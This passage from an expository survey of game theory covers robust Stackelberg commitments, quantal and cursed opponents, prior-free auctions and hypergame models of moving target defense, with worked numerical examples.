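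He also reports a laboratory experiment by Colin Camerer in which people did coordinate after a certain number of messages. As they repeated the game, they needed more and more messages, until coordination became impossible. Limited reasoning may therefore describe people's first attempts better than their later ones. It is also a weaker defence for software that can calculate best responses through hundreds of rounds.

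Players' reasoning may not need to be limited. Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, consider players with unlimited reasoning who are certain of one another's ability through many levels but not all of them. With this slight doubt, the negative result no longer holds. In a class of such models, every Bayesian Nash equilibrium in which each type strictly prefers its action survives small errors about beliefs. *Robust multiplicity with (transfinitely) vanishing naiveté* extends part of this result to cases where limited reasoning is only an "extremely remote rumor". The analyst still has to choose among the equilibria that survive.

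### Commitments that tolerate errors

A leader who does not trust any single prior can specify a set of plausible ones and prepare for the worst of them. Writing $\mathcal{P}$ for this set and keeping the earlier notation, the leader solves

$$\max_x \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; \sum_t p_t \sum_i x_i\, R^t_{i\,j_t(x)}.$$

*Computing the optimal distributionally-robust strategy to commit to* (Ananthanarayanan and Kroer, 2022) studies commitments of this kind. If the probability of type 1 could be anything from 0.6 to 0.95, committing to 2/3 guarantees only 2.87, so the leader chooses 1/2, which guarantees 3.5. If the range is 0.93 to 0.97, committing to 2/3 guarantees 3.53 and is better. The leader has to decide how wide to make the range. A range that is too narrow may exclude the true probability, while one that is too wide makes the leader give up payoff to guard against very unlikely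 priors.

The guarantee of 3.5 also depends on the strong Stackelberg convention. When the leader plays a with probability 1/2, a type 2 follower is indifferent between c and d. If it picks c, the leader gets 1.5.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved in *Pure or Unstable* that this weakness is typical. If a game has one follower type and the leader's payoffs are drawn at random, then with probability 1 there is a single best commitment. If that commitment is mixed, the follower always has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. Zero-sum games are an exception, because any two responses that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader. In most games the leader can break the tie by adjusting the commitment slightly, but a follower who makes small mistakes may still choose the response that is worse for the leader.

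This risk arises, for example, when a follower has to estimate the leader's strategy by watching it. Suppose a type 1 follower sees 100 of the leader's actions and treats the observed frequency as the true probability. If the leader plays a with probability 2/3, the observed frequency exceeds 2/3 about half the time, and the follower then plays c. The leader averages about 2.64, less than the 3 it would get by always playing b. If the leader plays a with probability 0.57 instead, the follower wrongly plays c less than 3 per cent of the time and the leader averages about 3.5. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) proves that the ideal commitment fails in this way in a broad class of games with two leader actions, and recommends moving slightly away from the tie.

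Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, do not assume any particular cause for the follower's mistakes. The follower may choose any action that gives it within $\delta$ of its best payoff, and the leader prepares for the worst of these:

$$\max_x \; \min_{j \in BR_\delta(x)} \sum_i x_i R_{ij}.$$

Here $BR_\delta(x)$ is the set of actions whose payoff is less than $\delta$ below the best. In the game with type 1 alone, the leader must make d better than c by at least $\delta$. The highest probability of a that does this is $(2-\delta)/3$, which gives the leader a payoff of $3.67 - \delta/3$. With $\delta = 0.3$, the leader gives up 0.1 to avoid a possible loss of 2.

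Gan and colleagues proved that, apart from some special games, the sacrifice shrinks to zero in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. A few linear programs can find the ordinary commitment against one follower type, but even approximating the robust commitment to high precision is NP-hard.

### Rules that need no prior

A designer who can choose the rules of the game may not need a prior. In the 1980s, the economist Robert Wilson criticised mechanisms that work only if the designer and participants have detailed common knowledge, such as the distribution of everyone's costs. He argued that game theory would become more useful as it relied less on such assumptions.

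Suppose a buyer needs the output of one power plant, and two generators make sealed offers. The lower offer wins, and the winner receives the price of the higher one. Each generator then does best to offer its true cost, whatever it believes about its rival, because any extra contract it won by offering less would lose money, and offering more could lose it a profitable contract without raising the price it receives.

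A buyer that uses the prior to limit what it pays saves money if the prior is right but can lose more if it is wrong. Suppose both generators' costs are independent and uniformly distributed between 20 and 40, and the buyer can run its own plant at a cost of 40. With no limit below 40, it pays 33.33 on average. A buyer who knows the distribution would refuse any offer above 30 and pay a winner at most 30. It would sometimes have to run its own plant, but its average cost would fall by 1.67 to 31.67. If fuel prices have risen and the costs actually lie between 30 and 40, that limit excludes both generators and the buyer pays 40, which is 3.33 more than the 36.67 it would pay on average without the limit.

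A player who cannot change the rules may still need a prior, although the Texas generators could calculate their best bids without one.

### Players with different pictures of the game

Players in an ordinary Bayesian game share a description of the possible types and payoffs, even when their priors differ. A hypergame gives each player its own description, which may be wrong, and specifies who knows about the differences. *Bayesian hypergame approach to equilibrium stability and robustness in moving target defense* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a defender who varies a system's protection to make attacks harder.

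The defender divides its resources among several targets and the attacker does the same. The system's true configuration is $\theta_0$, but the attacker perceives some configuration $\theta$ drawn from a distribution $P$, and assumes that the defender is playing the same Bayesian game. The defender knows both $\theta_0$ and $P$. A defence $x^*$ and an attack plan $y^*$ form a hyper Bayesian Nash equilibrium if

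$$x^* \in \arg\max_x \sum_\theta P(\theta)\, U_d(x, y^*(\theta), \theta_0), \qquad y^*(\theta) \in \arg\max_y U_a(x^*, y, \theta) \ \text{ for every } \theta.$$

In equilibrium, the defender does as well as it can in the real system, and each type of attacker does as well as it can in the system it perceives. Zhang and colleagues also call the equilibrium cognitively stable, meaning that each side sees the behaviour it expected, so the attacker has no reason to suspect that its picture of the system is wrong. The defender's payoffs in this model do not depend on what the attacker perceives, so the formula is the same as for an ordinary Bayesian Nash equilibrium and only the interpretation is new.

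A defender who commits first might prefer a strategy outside a hyper Bayesian Nash equilibrium and so alert the attacker. Zhang and colleagues give a set of linear equations that has a solution only if the best commitment is also such an equilibrium. In tests on randomly generated games with 5 to 10 targets and 5 to 10 attacker types, the equations identified at least 75 per cent of the cases in which the two coincided.

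They also state that a defender with a slightly wrong version of $P$ can keep the same strategy, but this is not always true. Suppose half the attackers always strike server A, the other half always strike server B, and protection is equally valuable at both. One equilibrium strategy for the defender is then to divide its protection evenly. If the defender thinks that 51 per cent strike server A, its only best response is to put all its protection there. The result can fail for priors on the border between two strategies, and in their simulations the strategy tolerates small errors at most priors but not all. The defender also needs to know how attackers misperceive the system, which may be harder to find out than what the attackers want.

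### Opponents who make mistakes

Quantal response replaces perfect optimisation with a rule in which better actions are more likely but no action is certain. If action $j$ has expected payoff $U_j$, the usual logit version gives it the probability

$$\sigma_j = \frac{e^{\lambda U_j}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the player chooses uniformly at random. As $\lambda$ grows, the choice approaches a best response. Mistakes that lose more payoff are therefore rarer than those that lose less, whereas the method of Gan and colleagues treats every mistake within $\delta$ as equally possible.

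In the commitment game with type 1 alone, a leader who plays a with probability 2/3 makes the follower indifferent. A quantal follower then plays c half the time, whatever the value of $\lambda$, and the leader gets 2.67 instead of 3.67. Against a follower with $\lambda = 5$, the leader's best commitment is to play a with probability 0.44, which gives it 3.38. If the follower is in fact a perfect optimiser, the same commitment gives the leader 3.44, which is 0.22 less than it could have got.

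*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of protection in simulated networks of 8 and 16 machines. The defender chooses how likely each machine is to have a decoy, and the attacker sees these probabilities before picking a target. The payoffs come from published severity scores for real software flaws, under an older and a newer scoring system. Rahman and colleagues compared commitments designed for quantal attackers with the strong Stackelberg commitment.

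The first test gave the defender the wrong $\lambda$. It paired six assumed values with six true ones in each of four games, and the quantal commitment did better than the strong Stackelberg commitment in all 144 combinations, including those where the two values matched. On the larger network with the newer scores, its advantage was between 0.03 and 0.49 points, on payoffs of about −77. The strong Stackelberg commitment makes five machines equally attractive to the attacker and assumes that the attacker will pick the one the defender prefers. A quantal attacker divides its attacks equally among them, so the defender gets about −77.4 instead of the −76.9 it expects. With the older scores, nine machines tie, and the same assumption overstates the payoff by about 17 points.

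Next, they kept the commitment designed for $\lambda = 2$ and changed the attacker's decision rule. The commitment did better than the Stackelberg one against 12 of 18 attackers, slightly worse against 4 and about the same against 2. The 18 included some quantal attackers. Its largest advantage was 1.08 points, against an attacker who chose, among targets almost as good as the best, the one that hurt the defender most. It did 0.12 to 0.24 points worse against attackers who concentrated on a single best target, including one who took the best target most of the time and otherwise chose at random.

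The abstract reports much larger gains, of 46 to 175 per cent, from a separate test of 25 parameter settings with rescaled payoffs. Rahman and colleagues do not reconcile these figures with their main results, where the gain of 0.49 points is about 0.6 per cent. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. No human attackers took part, and the suggested values of $\lambda$ for people, typically between 0.5 and 2, come from experiments on physical security.

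A less rational attacker can be more dangerous. In the smaller network with the newer scores, the defender's best payoff was −47.3 against an almost random attacker, fell to −51.2 at $\lambda = 0.5$, and rose towards −48.9 as the attacker approached perfect optimisation. A defender can more easily steer an attacker who reliably takes the best target than one who often takes the second best.

### Neglecting what actions reveal

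Some mistakes follow a pattern that random noise does not capture. In a cursed equilibrium, a concept introduced by the economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin, players correctly predict how often others take each action but neglect how those actions depend on private information. Writing $\sigma_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid t_{-i})$ for the probability that the others take actions $a_{-i}$ when their types are $t_{-i}$, a fully cursed player $i$ assumes that every combination of types follows the average

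$$\bar\sigma_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid t_i) = \sum_{t_{-i}} p(t_{-i} \mid t_i)\, \sigma_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid t_{-i}),$$

and chooses a best response to it. A partly cursed player gives this average a weight $\chi$ between 0 and 1 and gives the others' true strategies the rest.

Suppose a farmer's grain is equally likely to be dry or damp, and only the farmer knows which. Dry grain is worth 10 to a buyer and 8 to the farmer, while damp grain is worth 4 to the buyer and 3 to the farmer. The price is fixed at 6, and both decide simultaneously whether to trade. The farmer will sell only damp grain, so a buyer who understands this refuses. A fully cursed buyer correctly expects the farmer to sell half the time but values the grain at the average of 7, and therefore agrees to trade and loses 2 on every purchase. A partly cursed buyer values the grain at $4 + 3\chi$ and makes the same mistake if $\chi$ exceeds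 2/3.

The error does no harm when values are private, because each player's payoff then depends on the other players' types only through their actions. The two generators would choose the same outputs whether or not they were cursed. When values are interdependent, the error can change the outcome. In the supply-function experiment, the students who inferred nothing about their own costs from a high price behaved much as this theory predicts.

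*Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) adapts the idea to games with several moves. Its players draw conclusions from moves they have seen but neglect what they could learn from events that have not yet happened. If the farmer answered first, such a buyer would recognise the offer to sell as a sign of damp grain and refuse. The paper also suggests that the original error could persist when players learn from records of how often others took each action. A buyer whose records show how many farmers sold, but not whose grain was damp, could trade for years without seeing the connection between the two.
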